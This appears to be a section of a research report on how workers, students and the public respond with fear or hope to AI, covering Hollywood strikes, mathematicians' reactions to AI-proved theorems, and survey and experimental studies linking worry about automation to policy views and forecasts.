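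Screenwriters and actors had strong unions, and their contracts with the studios expired in 2023. The Writers Guild of America went on strike from 2 May to 27 September, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA from 14 July to 9 November. Pay was the largest issue in both strikes, but AI became one of the hardest to settle.

In 2023, screenwriters feared that producers would generate a poor draft with a chatbot in minutes, then hire a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate, which is lower than the rate for an original script. They mostly did not argue that chatbots could replace them, and the chatbots of the time could not have. The contract they won rules out paying the lower rate in this way. AI output does not count as a writer's draft or as source material, and studios must tell writers when they hand over AI-generated text. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may use it themselves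 if the studio agrees.

The actors were concerned about AI copies of their faces and voices. Their negotiators said that the studios wanted to scan background actors for a single day's pay and then use the scans indefinitely, which the studios denied. Under the final agreement, studios need an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica, and must pay for it. Of the actors who voted, 78 per cent approved the agreement, compared with 99 per cent of the writers who voted on theirs, partly because some actors thought the protection against AI was too weak. Video-game performers later went on strike for almost a year, mainly over AI.

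Freelance illustrators and translators have no such contracts. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members and received 787 replies. Twenty-six per cent of illustrators and 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and more than three quarters of each group expected it to reduce their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) avoids this problem by using records from Upwork, a website for freelance work. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing services got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less than those in less affected kinds of work.

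Artists also object to the use of their work without permission, so money alone would not settle their complaints. An illustrator whose drawings were used this way is competing with software trained on her own work. In the Society of Authors survey, more than nine in ten respondents wanted AI developers to ask for consent, and nearly as many worried about AI imitating their style, voice or likeness. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement compensated them for the piracy but did not give them the right to refuse AI training. Earlier in the same case, the judge had ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law.

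Artists also care about doing the work themselves. In a survey by Shao and colleagues, workers in arts, design and media wanted AI to take over few of their tasks. An accountant may be glad to hand over their main task, but a novelist who handed over the writing would have little left that she wanted to do.

### Mathematicians

In mathematics, AI went from giving unreliable help to proving famous theorems within a few months. OpenAI's model o4-mini impressed leading mathematicians at a meeting in 2025, but some of them worried afterwards that its convincing proofs might be wrong. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, told Live Science that the models were much better at sounding right than at being right. On 2 June 2026 a group of mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union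 endorsed. The Next Web reported that they advised policymakers, "Don't believe the hype", because technology companies profit from overstating what their products can do.

The companies did have that incentive, but by then their claims were coming true. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the turning point to mid-May, when AI began to solve some of the hardest open problems. That month an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, one of the best-known problems in discrete geometry. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet.

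Days later the International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 attendees for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and was surprised that many were optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, expected people to supply new theories while AI filled in technical details. As AI improved, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Jordan Ellenberg had made the same argument in a 2014 book, pointing out that mathematicians stop calling something research once a computer can do it.

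Jacob Tsimerman, another of that year's medallists, disagreed and announced that he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He expected AI to become better than mathematicians at their research "very shortly". Several mathematicians told Understanding AI's reporter that AI would not be good at building new theories. Tsimerman was sceptical, because people had first said that AI would never do mathematics and then that it would never do research mathematics. Some mathematicians called his departure a betrayal and thought he was frightening students, according to Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*. Tsimerman replied that people should be able to talk about "true-but-scary things".

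The reassuring view lasted a few more weeks. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on Schneier on Security, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", at least for the time being. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

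Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same problem for months with a colleague at Anthropic and with AI. In a public statement, he said that OpenAI's staff warned him at a meeting two days before the announcement, asking the question that became the title of Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* OpenAI disputes his account of the affair. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled" to see it solved, and said the heroes of the story were two Spanish mathematicians whose method both teams had built on.

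Students took the news harder. Gireeja Ranade, who teaches at Berkeley, describes their reactions in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog. The day after the announcement, one student asked her to explain the result and added, "I really need some therapy." Another had lost the will to make any effort because the models could do everything from a prompt. Ranade thinks her generation was lucky because they came to love hard problems by struggling with them.

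In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gave his own view mainly as three lines of the letter A. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years and had once shared the common opinion that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI had now solved one, and he thought honesty required him to stick to that test. He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem, and he did not know what careers to suggest to his graduate students.

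On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* with an invitation to others to sign. They accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields, but objected that companies were using those problems as a benchmark in a race, which they thought harmful to mathematics as a science and a community. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier, and Howlett describes Tao's growing concern in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. In the same week as the declaration, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been planning since before the Navier–Stokes news.

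Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of one proof that if a human had produced it, "it would be an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Two days later Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a post on a blog that had published many critics of AI, collected short responses from mathematicians. They had volunteered, so they do not represent the whole profession, but they disagreed widely:

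- Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction".
- Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in two of the solutions. He was "stunned", and concluded that mathematicians should take a much broader view of what they do.
- Xiaolei Wu found that AI had solved almost all the major problems in his area, about a year before he expected it. He noticed people still insisting that the problems solved in their own fields had not been important.
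- Nicholas Williams thought it the end of an era, and sad "for those of us who like to solve problems".
- Henry Bradford felt "disorientation and bewilderment" and worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject.

Henry Wilton angrily called the release "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for" and objected that OpenAI had not said who wrote the papers, submitted the papers to journals, or revealed how often its attempts failed. He also argued that the models had learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made available for free. Illustrators made a similar complaint, but mathematicians had published their proofs for others to use. The Association for Human Mathematics complained, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

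In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) rejected that complaint. He wrote that anyone may try to solve an open problem, and that mathematicians who want AI companies to hold back need a reason based on the public interest, not their own careers. He did want mathematicians to press the companies on safety and the pace of AI progress. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had as much reason for resentment as anyone, because one of the 372 results proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on for most of her career. She told him that the paper read like something written on psychedelics, and that no one could follow it without AI's help. But she had always believed the conjecture, when many colleagues did not, and she could imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians who have ideas that AI can check and carry out.

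Sceptics would once have had a strong argument against proofs that people cannot yet follow, but many of the new ones come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that its models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central claim about prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the evening before had asked him whether that would take several more years, and he had advised against being sure. Four days later, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) predicted that people on social media would seize on any oddity in the Lean code to declare the latest proofs false, and wrote that he was done arguing with "flat-earthers".

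That same week OpenAI settled the two best-known open problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best plan under constraints. Sophie Huiberts works on the simplex method, a standard procedure that searches for the best plan by moving from corner to corner along the edges of a many-dimensional shape. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, she accepted one of the results without reading the proof, because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. OpenAI's model proved that on some shapes even the shortest walk is enormously long. Huiberts called this the end of an era but found a use for it. She and her colleagues had already shown that slightly shifting the constraints makes the method fast on every shape, so the new result shows that the shift helps.

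It is too early to know what will happen to mathematicians' jobs. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told Scientific American that American graduate programmes were already admitting fewer students. He mentioned funding cuts and visa restrictions, and feared that stories about AI would become an excuse for more cuts. Universities pay mathematicians largely to teach, and Geordie Williamson, who has written papers with AI companies, doubts that teaching posts will fall much. He would still press a button to stop AI from doing mathematics if he could, as would about half of the doctoral students the magazine's reporter asked.

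Williamson opened his talk at the congress by quoting a colleague, Zhiwei Yun: "AI is destroying my journey." Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that academic mathematics exists to produce understanding, and that people who lack it cannot work out which questions to ask. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise. He imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and guides who can explain them, and thinks mathematicians would be delighted and start asking questions at once. Understanding AI's reporter heard similar views from several others at the congress. If Litt is right, AI could take over proving theorems and leave mathematicians the part of the work they value most, but universities and governments would have to agree to pay for that part.

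### Denial, organisation and early adoption

In these professions, people who underestimated AI more often felt reassured than frightened. Deng expected AI to help mathematicians, not replace them, and most of the programmers Stack Overflow surveyed felt safe. Tsimerman, who was among the most alarmed, predicted the coming months more accurately than his calmer colleagues. The medical students who avoided radiology, by contrast, overestimated AI. Aaronson's description of the people who reject checked proofs suggests that hostility to AI companies is a more likely source of outright denial of AI's abilities than fear for one's job, though he is describing opponents who annoy him.

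Doubts about what AI can do are sometimes justified. Radiologists who doubted Hinton were right, and so were programmers who distrusted ChatGPT's code in 2022. Doubt becomes denial when people keep it after the evidence has changed, which is easier when evidence is slow to arrive or hard to check. Programmers can find out in minutes whether code runs, and mathematicians can now check proofs in a similar way with Lean. It is harder to check whether a drawing is good, which may be why illustrators and AI companies keep disagreeing about the quality of AI pictures.

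Fear led workers to organise where they had someone to bargain with and something to withhold. The Hollywood unions had both, since a few studios needed their members' work and the contracts had expired. Illustrators sell to thousands of clients who can buy pictures elsewhere, so they turned to the courts. Mathematicians organised quickly but have little to withhold, because AI companies can attack published problems without their consent. They do have prestige, which the companies want, and OpenAI has an advisory group of distinguished mathematicians. Some critics, such as Max Weinreich, have called on colleagues to refuse to use AI at all. Radiologists had less need to organise, because hospitals could not lawfully do without them and were already short of them.

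Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, thinks his colleagues should follow the screenwriters' example. He told Scientific American that mathematicians have more in common with artists than with computer scientists, and in Boston Review he used Henri Poincaré's description of mathematics as a "free creative art". Mathematicians and screenwriters are similar in their motives, but mathematicians have less bargaining power. A studio that breaks its agreement with the writers could face another strike, while a company that ignores mathematicians' declarations mainly risks its reputation.

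People adopted AI early when they could try it on their own work, keep the benefit and stop when it failed, as programmers could. But fear also pushed people into using it. One doctoral student at the congress wished that none of it had happened, yet paid for an expensive Claude subscription to keep up with his rivals. "You're hurting yourself if you don't have a subscription," he said. A survey of AI use would count people who adopt it for that reason the same way as enthusiasts.

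In three of the four professions, fear or actual loss was greatest among people at the start of their careers: the medical students of 2020, the young programmers missing from the payrolls, and the mathematics students who asked for therapy. Naomi Sweeting, a mathematician at MIT, described a "class divide" between excited people at the top of her field and a much larger group with less job security. Established members of a profession already have a reputation and often a permanent post, while a beginner has to decide whether to spend years training for a job that may have changed by the time she qualifies. The experience of radiology suggests that frightening forecasts can put students off even when the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

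## Do fear and hope change how people work, vote and want AI governed?

Some behaviour that people blame on fear of AI is easy to count, such as workers refusing to use the software or students avoiding computer science. It is harder to show that fear is the cause, because someone who avoids AI may simply have found it useless. Researchers can ask people for their reasons, though people may not know or admit them. Experiments can show cause by randomly giving some people alarming or encouraging news about AI and comparing their answers with those of people who saw none, but most measure only what people say a few minutes later.

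### Workers who refuse AI

About half of American employees use AI at work once a year or less, according to Gallup's February 2026 survey. Some have no AI tools, but many choose not to use the ones they have. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*, an analysis for Gallup, compares the reasons given by workers whose employers provide AI but who use it a few times a month or less. Workers could give more than one reason.

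| Reason | Never use AI | Use it infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

The two groups differ most over ethics and usefulness. Jones (2026) points out in *Why your employees aren't using AI* that fear of being replaced was also among the reasons for refusing AI, but O'Brien and Sanders describe it as a lesser one. Many refusers say AI can't help with their jobs, so they are unlikely to expect it to replace them.

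Two of the workers O'Brien and Sanders interviewed show that people's use of AI can be a poor guide to how they feel about it. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI every week for mundane tasks but won't let it make her slides, because "it took me time to hone up my skill". Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia, uses AI regularly and believes it could soon replace him. He plans to start a business escorting sedated patients between appointments, and has been asking chatbots how to save for retirement. Counting non-users would miss both Segal's fear and Pisone's partial refusal.

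These are workers' own explanations, so they can't show what would change if the worry went away. Frightened workers may also find it easier to mention ethics or privacy than to admit fear. In Kemp's figures for employees with AI tools, 78 per cent of those who strongly agreed that their manager supported using AI were frequent users, compared with 44 per cent of the rest. This is an association. Support may encourage use, but managers may also be keener on AI in jobs where it works well.

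### Fewer computer science students

In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 per cent at American four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students, while total enrolment hardly changed. Undergraduate enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2 per cent. These preliminary figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Fear of AI may have led some students to choose health subjects over computing, but the figures don't show why students chose their subjects.

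Students' worries about AI probably affected what they chose to study. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 16 per cent of college students said in October 2025 that they had already changed their field of study because of AI's potential impact. But the question didn't cover which fields they had moved to, so that figure would include students who switched into computer science to learn about AI. About one in seven said that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling in college at all. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) surveyed 80 high-school students on whether generative AI had affected their decision about studying computing. It had made about nine of them (11 per cent) more inclined to study it and about eight (10 per cent) less inclined.

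Enrolment figures are also mixed. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* grouped degrees by the AI exposure of the jobs they usually lead to. Enrolment in the most exposed group was 8 per cent higher than in 2017, despite the fall in computer science. If students were avoiding jobs exposed to AI, enrolment in that group should have fallen, unless they don't know which jobs are exposed. Some of the interest in computing has also moved outside computer science degrees. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* cites a survey of 130 universities in which 62 per cent reported falling computer science enrolment in 2025–26, while programmes in AI grew at 56 per cent of institutions. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that computer science staff at Northwestern University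 now teach fewer of their own students and more from other subjects, and that the department wants to hire three more professors.

The decline began a year earlier. The economist Jacob Light, who studied it using records of more than 50 million course sections, did not blame AI. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* lists his five possible causes: a weaker market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, weaker preparation in maths, demographic shifts connected with immigration, and the rise of data science. His data cannot separate their effects. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions a new limit on federal loans for graduate students among the pressures on enrolment.

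Even a student who avoids programming because of AI may not be acting out of fear. Employment of young software developers had already fallen by nearly 20 per cent by July 2025, and a student who knows this may calmly choose nursing instead. The figures show only that computer science has become less popular while AI has improved, and other factors may have contributed to the decline.

### Taxes, unions and retraining

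In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) studied whether fear of automation itself changes what workers ask of the government. In March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, they surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work. They asked people how likely they thought they were to lose their job, or be unable to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent, and 38 per cent of people put their chance above one half. College graduates gave lower answers than other workers, but under-forties in the top tenth of earners put the risk at nearly 50 per cent.

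In the half of the sample that received no further information, workers who feared automation wanted more redistribution. Those who saw no risk favoured an average income tax below 15 per cent, while those certain of losing their jobs favoured a rate of about a third. Workers who feared automation were also more inclined to join a union, retrain or change occupation. These are correlations, and Golin and Rauh point out that a worker who adapts slowly might both fear machines and want a larger welfare state.

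To test for cause, they told the other half what risk people in the same occupation had reported in a 2020 survey. Half of this group read that the number came from expert economists at Oxford, and half that it came from people in similar jobs. Each person also saw how the number compared with their own estimate, so it was bad news for some people and good news for others. If Δ is the number they saw minus their own estimate, both as fractions of 1, then the effect on an index of support for redistribution, in standard deviations, is roughly:

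effect = 0.06 + 0.22 × Δ

A paralegal who had put her risk at 20 per cent and learned that her colleagues put theirs at 45 per cent has a Δ of 0.25. Her support for redistribution is predicted to rise by 0.06 + 0.055, or about 0.11 of a standard deviation, which is small. The effect was larger for people who received very bad news, meaning an estimate at least 50 points above their own. Their preferred average tax rate rose by 4 percentage points, and their stated likelihood of joining a union rose by 9.3 points. Good news had no consistent effect on support for redistribution, though very good news reduced support for government spending on retraining and on income support for the poor.

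The number Golin and Rauh gave people raised their estimates of the risk but did not make them more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. In the group that was not given the number, people who were more afraid were also more likely to plan to retrain, perhaps because people who already mean to leave an occupation are more willing to see it as doomed. In Germany, Lergetporer and colleagues showed official figures to workers in highly automatable occupations, and this raised planned training, so it is still unclear whether learning about the risk leads people to retrain. The German figures measured how many tasks a machine could do, while Golin and Rauh's number was only other workers' average guess.

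### Slowing the change or adapting to it

People's views on policy also vary with who they think will gain from AI. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Each respondent read about a company adopting generative AI and predicted the effects on its profits, sales, product quality, prices, hiring and wages, on inequality within occupations, and on whether workers would become better at their jobs or redundant. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on four groups.

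The largest group, the "Substituters" (37.5 per cent), expected companies to profit while workers lost jobs and pay and customers got worse products at higher prices. "Complementers" (33.5 per cent) thought AI would improve workers' skills and the company's products, though even they tended to expect less hiring. Another 17 per cent did not know what would happen, and 12 per cent expected little change.

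Respondents could choose up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular in all the groups. Substituters more often chose measures meant to prevent job losses, such as taxing and regulating AI and reducing immigration, while Complementers more often chose education and retraining. Restricting trade was an exception, as Complementers favored it more than Substituters did. Complementers, though hopeful about AI, still wanted the government to spend money on helping people adapt.

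These findings are associations and don't establish cause. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in the United States and, in Canada, for the New Democratic Party, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. But they cast those votes in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers asked about AI in 2023, so beliefs about generative AI can't have decided the votes. More likely, people's politics shaped their view of AI, or something else, such as where they live and what work they do, shaped both.

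The party divide may already have changed. Borwein and colleagues note that the Trump administration has since allied itself with the large AI companies, though many Republican voters expect AI to replace workers. They think Republican politicians might redirect those voters' worries towards immigration, as populist parties did with worries about earlier automation. In Anthropic's survey two years later, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally worried about job loss.

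### When a politician makes the argument

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how politicians' statements about automation and AI affect people's support for political action. They preregistered the experiment, filing their plan publicly before collecting data. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, and a control group read none. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

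When shown no statement, 66 per cent of respondents thought AI would reduce jobs, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change each statement caused, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
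| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Fear and hope both moved opinion in the expected direction, and fear moved it further. The statements had less effect on support for specific policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The optimistic and balanced statements also raised support for tax credits for innovation.

The researchers assigned the statements at random, so these effects are causal, but they are effects of whole statements and not of fear alone. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, then promised policies to protect workers, and some readers may have been responding to the promise. Readers of the pessimistic statement also did not rate the risk to their own jobs any higher than other people did.

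The effects on policy views did not appear in a follow-up about two months later. Only 2,991 people took part, roughly 750 for each version, so the follow-up could easily have missed an effect smaller than about five points. Trump's election and the fall of the German government had also happened in the meantime. Still, one speech seems unlikely to change views for long. About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent did. The balanced petition received 52 per cent of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36 per cent and the optimistic one 12 per cent.

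Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a campaign issue, since speeches about it make people more moderate and less active. But the pessimistic speech did not make people less active, so the conclusion applies better to politicians who give hopeful or balanced speeches than to those who give pessimistic ones. It also rests on opinion in 2024, when AI could do much less.

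### Does fear change policy views?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether fear changes policy views, and on which policies it makes people want. The bad news in Golin and Rauh's experiment raised support for redistribution. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. Those workers became more favourable to an automation tax and to regulating AI, but not to ordinary redistribution. Other experiments found little or no effect on policy views. Golin and Rauh report that Ladreit (2022) gave people information about automation across the whole economy. This changed their view of the general risk, but not their view of the risk to their own occupation or the policies they favoured. Menon and Zhang found that forecasts that AI would arrive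 sooner barely changed policy views.

One explanation is that people change their minds about policy only when their own work is threatened. That fits the findings of Golin and Rauh, Anelli and colleagues, and Ladreit, but not those of Battiston and colleagues, whose readers wanted more intervention without feeling any less safe themselves. A statement that comes with a politician's promise may affect readers differently from a statistic alone, because it gives them a policy to agree with. The studies also presented different technologies as the threat. In 2022 many people would have pictured a robot arm or a self-checkout, and redistribution is an old remedy for that kind of automation. A worker watching a language model do her job might well think first of regulating the model.

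The evidence that fear can shift policy views is reasonably good, but the shifts are mostly small. Only one of these experiments checked whether the shifts last, and it found no sign that they do.

### Trust in democracy

Fear about jobs might also affect whether people think politics can help them. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of the countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held that view were less satisfied with how democracy works and less involved in political discussion and decisions about technology. The association remained after the researchers accounted for respondents' politics, attitudes to technology and social background. General distrust of institutions could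 still explain it, because a distrustful person may expect both governments and employers to let workers down.

*Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, a University of Vienna press release on AlphaGalileo, describes experiments in Britain and the United States in which people read a scenario where AI either replaced human labour or created new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with AI's future. The press release presents this as proof that seeing AI as a job killer causes dissatisfaction with democracy.

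The experiments show that describing AI differently changed people's answers. But they compared a gloomy scenario with a cheerful one, so the cheerful one may have raised trust as much as the gloomy one lowered it. The American experiment by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs had only 400 participants, and reading one scenario is very different from worrying about a job for years. The study also doesn't support the idea that public debate should play down job losses. If the losses are coming, people who lose trust when they hear about them are reacting to true information, and a government that had hidden that information would deserve less trust.

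The evidence that fear makes people withdraw from politics is less clear than the press release suggests. Golin and Rauh's results support the claim, since workers were more likely to plan not to vote the worse the news was compared with their own estimates. Battiston and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their pessimistic speech did not change people's willingness to sign a petition, while their optimistic speech reduced it, so people who read the pessimistic speech ended up slightly more willing to sign. The pessimistic speech offered a remedy, and the petitions gave people something easy to do. People may withdraw when they feel threatened and see nothing to support, but no experiment has yet compared the same threat with and without a remedy.

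### What a guaranteed income would not replace

Most of the policies in these studies offer workers money, training or protection from competition. Jacobs surveyed workers in four countries about what else they would lose along with a job. He sorted them into four profiles by what they mainly valued in their work, and asked how they would spend their time if they could no longer do their job but still received an income.

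| Profile | Share of workers | Main value of work | Commonest plans without the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | Volunteering or caring (57%) |
| Transactional | 26% | Pay and benefits | Leisure or travel (79%) |
| Community | 23% | Company and belonging | Volunteering or caring (51%) |
| Status-driven | 17% | Recognition and prestige | Paid work, such as a new job or business (55%) |

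The profiles are spread very evenly across occupations and incomes, though one might expect professionals to care about purpose and manual workers about pay. The fifth of workers who would refuse even 120 per cent of their salary to leave are also evenly spread. They make up 21 per cent of white-collar and 17 per cent of blue-collar workers, and between 18 and 22 per cent of workers on low, middle and high incomes.

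Jacobs offered people a guaranteed income in steps of ten per cent of their salary and recorded the lowest offer for which they would leave their job. The median was 80 per cent for intrinsic workers, 70 for transactional and 60 for status-driven. The gap between intrinsic and transactional workers falls to about two percentage points after adjusting for income, occupation, country and other traits, or to five or six if the calculation includes people who refused every offer. Status-driven workers would accept the least, probably because most of them intend to earn recognition elsewhere, but AI might take away the paid work they would need to do so.

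People who thought AI was more likely to automate their job asked for less money to leave it. Each standard deviation of perceived threat lowered the amount by two to four percentage points of salary, with a larger difference among intrinsic and community workers than among transactional ones. Jacobs stresses that this is only an association. Pessimistic people may both accept less and expect the worst from AI, or workers may feel they have less to give up by leaving a job they think is about to disappear.

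The political results are also correlational. Transactional workers were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, and the most in favour of redistribution and of dismantling existing political institutions. But expecting AI to damage jobs in one's own industry was associated with a steeper rise in political pessimism, and in the belief that the system is "rigged", among the other three profiles. Jacobs uses this to help explain why people hurt by automation have often voted for right-wing populists who do not promise them more welfare, even in countries with generous benefits. Benefit payments do not restore the purpose, companionship or standing these people may have lost.

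The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a government could compensate displaced workers in full and still face their anger. Jacobs's survey can't confirm it, because it recorded people's fears and their politics at the same time. The politics may have come first, since someone who already thinks the system is rigged has reason to expect that employers will use AI against people like him.

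## Does being fearful or hopeful predict what people forecast?

People often explain a forecast by the mood of the person who made it. One writer supposedly expects mass unemployment because she is frightened, and another expects a boom because he is excited. Whether moods work this way may depend on what people are forecasting:

- how soon AI will be able to do skilled work
- how many jobs will go
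- how well things will turn out

Emotional stance means whether a person is fearful, hopeful, both or neither about AI. It almost certainly matches forecasts of how well things will turn out, because anyone who expects AI to make life worse has a reason to fear it. Forecasts of dates and job numbers are a better test, because people who expect the same date or number can feel differently about it.

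### Wishes, moods and probabilities

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more probable because one wants it. Psychologists have looked for it since the 1950s with a card game. The experimenter tells people how many cards in a deck carry a mark and asks whether the next card will have one. Some people win money if it does, and others lose money. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed these and similar experiments and found that people predicted a marked card more often when it would win them money. Outside the card game the evidence was much thinner, and wishes had little consistent effect when people had to state a probability. Windschitl and colleagues later suggested that most people judge the odds realistically and lean towards what they want only when they have to guess.

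A pollster who asks whether AI "will" or "will not" cause mass unemployment invites a guess, at least from people who have no firm view. Asking for probabilities, with reasons, should reduce the influence of wishes on the answers.

Paul Slovic, Melissa Finucane and their colleagues studied a different short cut, the affect heuristic, in which people base their judgements of something on their overall feeling about it. People who think a technology is risky tend to think it less useful, even though risky technologies are often useful in reality, since people wouldn't tolerate them otherwise. Finucane and colleagues found in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that this tendency grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. They also found that information about a technology's benefits could change people's view of its risks, though it did not mention the risks.

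Unpleasant feelings do not all have the same effect. In one experiment in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) induced fear or anger in students, who then judged how likely various good and bad events were in their own lives. The fearful students were more pessimistic, while the angry students were more optimistic, much as happy people are. Lerner and Keltner attribute this difference to frightened people feeling uncertain and powerless, while angry people feel sure of what has happened and able to do something about it.

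These findings conflict when applied to a worried worker. Marta, the hypothetical translator, does not want agencies to drop her, so desirability bias would lower her estimate of the chance that they will, while her fear would raise it. If she were also angry with the companies that trained their models on translators' work, her anger would lower it. Nobody knows how large each effect would be, because the psychologists studied cards, nuclear power and heart attacks rather than AI. The forecasting surveys about AI did not measure anger, though artists and mathematicians have expressed a lot of it.

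### How well will things turn out?

Ratings of AI fit the affect heuristic fairly well. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios for the next ten years, drawn at random from 71 that included "AI destroys many jobs" and "AI runs companies". They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky and useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad.

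Members of the public who saw more risk in these developments also saw less use in them, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. Risk and usefulness together accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in whether members of the public thought the developments good or bad. Many of them seem to have made something close to a single judgement across all three ratings. Brauner and colleagues accept that people were reacting emotionally to brief descriptions more than weighing up consequences. But some of the pattern probably comes from which scenarios each person happened to get. AI destroying humanity would be both very risky and useless, and someone who got several scenarios like that would rate risk high and usefulness low.

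Experts who have thought hard about AI might rely less on their feelings when they make forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little about them.

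The paper also contains a more dramatic comparison, which is probably wrong. It reports that 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot, and 34 per cent of those who had thought little, gave an extremely bad outcome a more than 10 per cent chance. But another table lists the median answer as 5 per cent for both groups. If 71 per cent of the first group had answered more than 10 per cent, its median would also be above 10 per cent.

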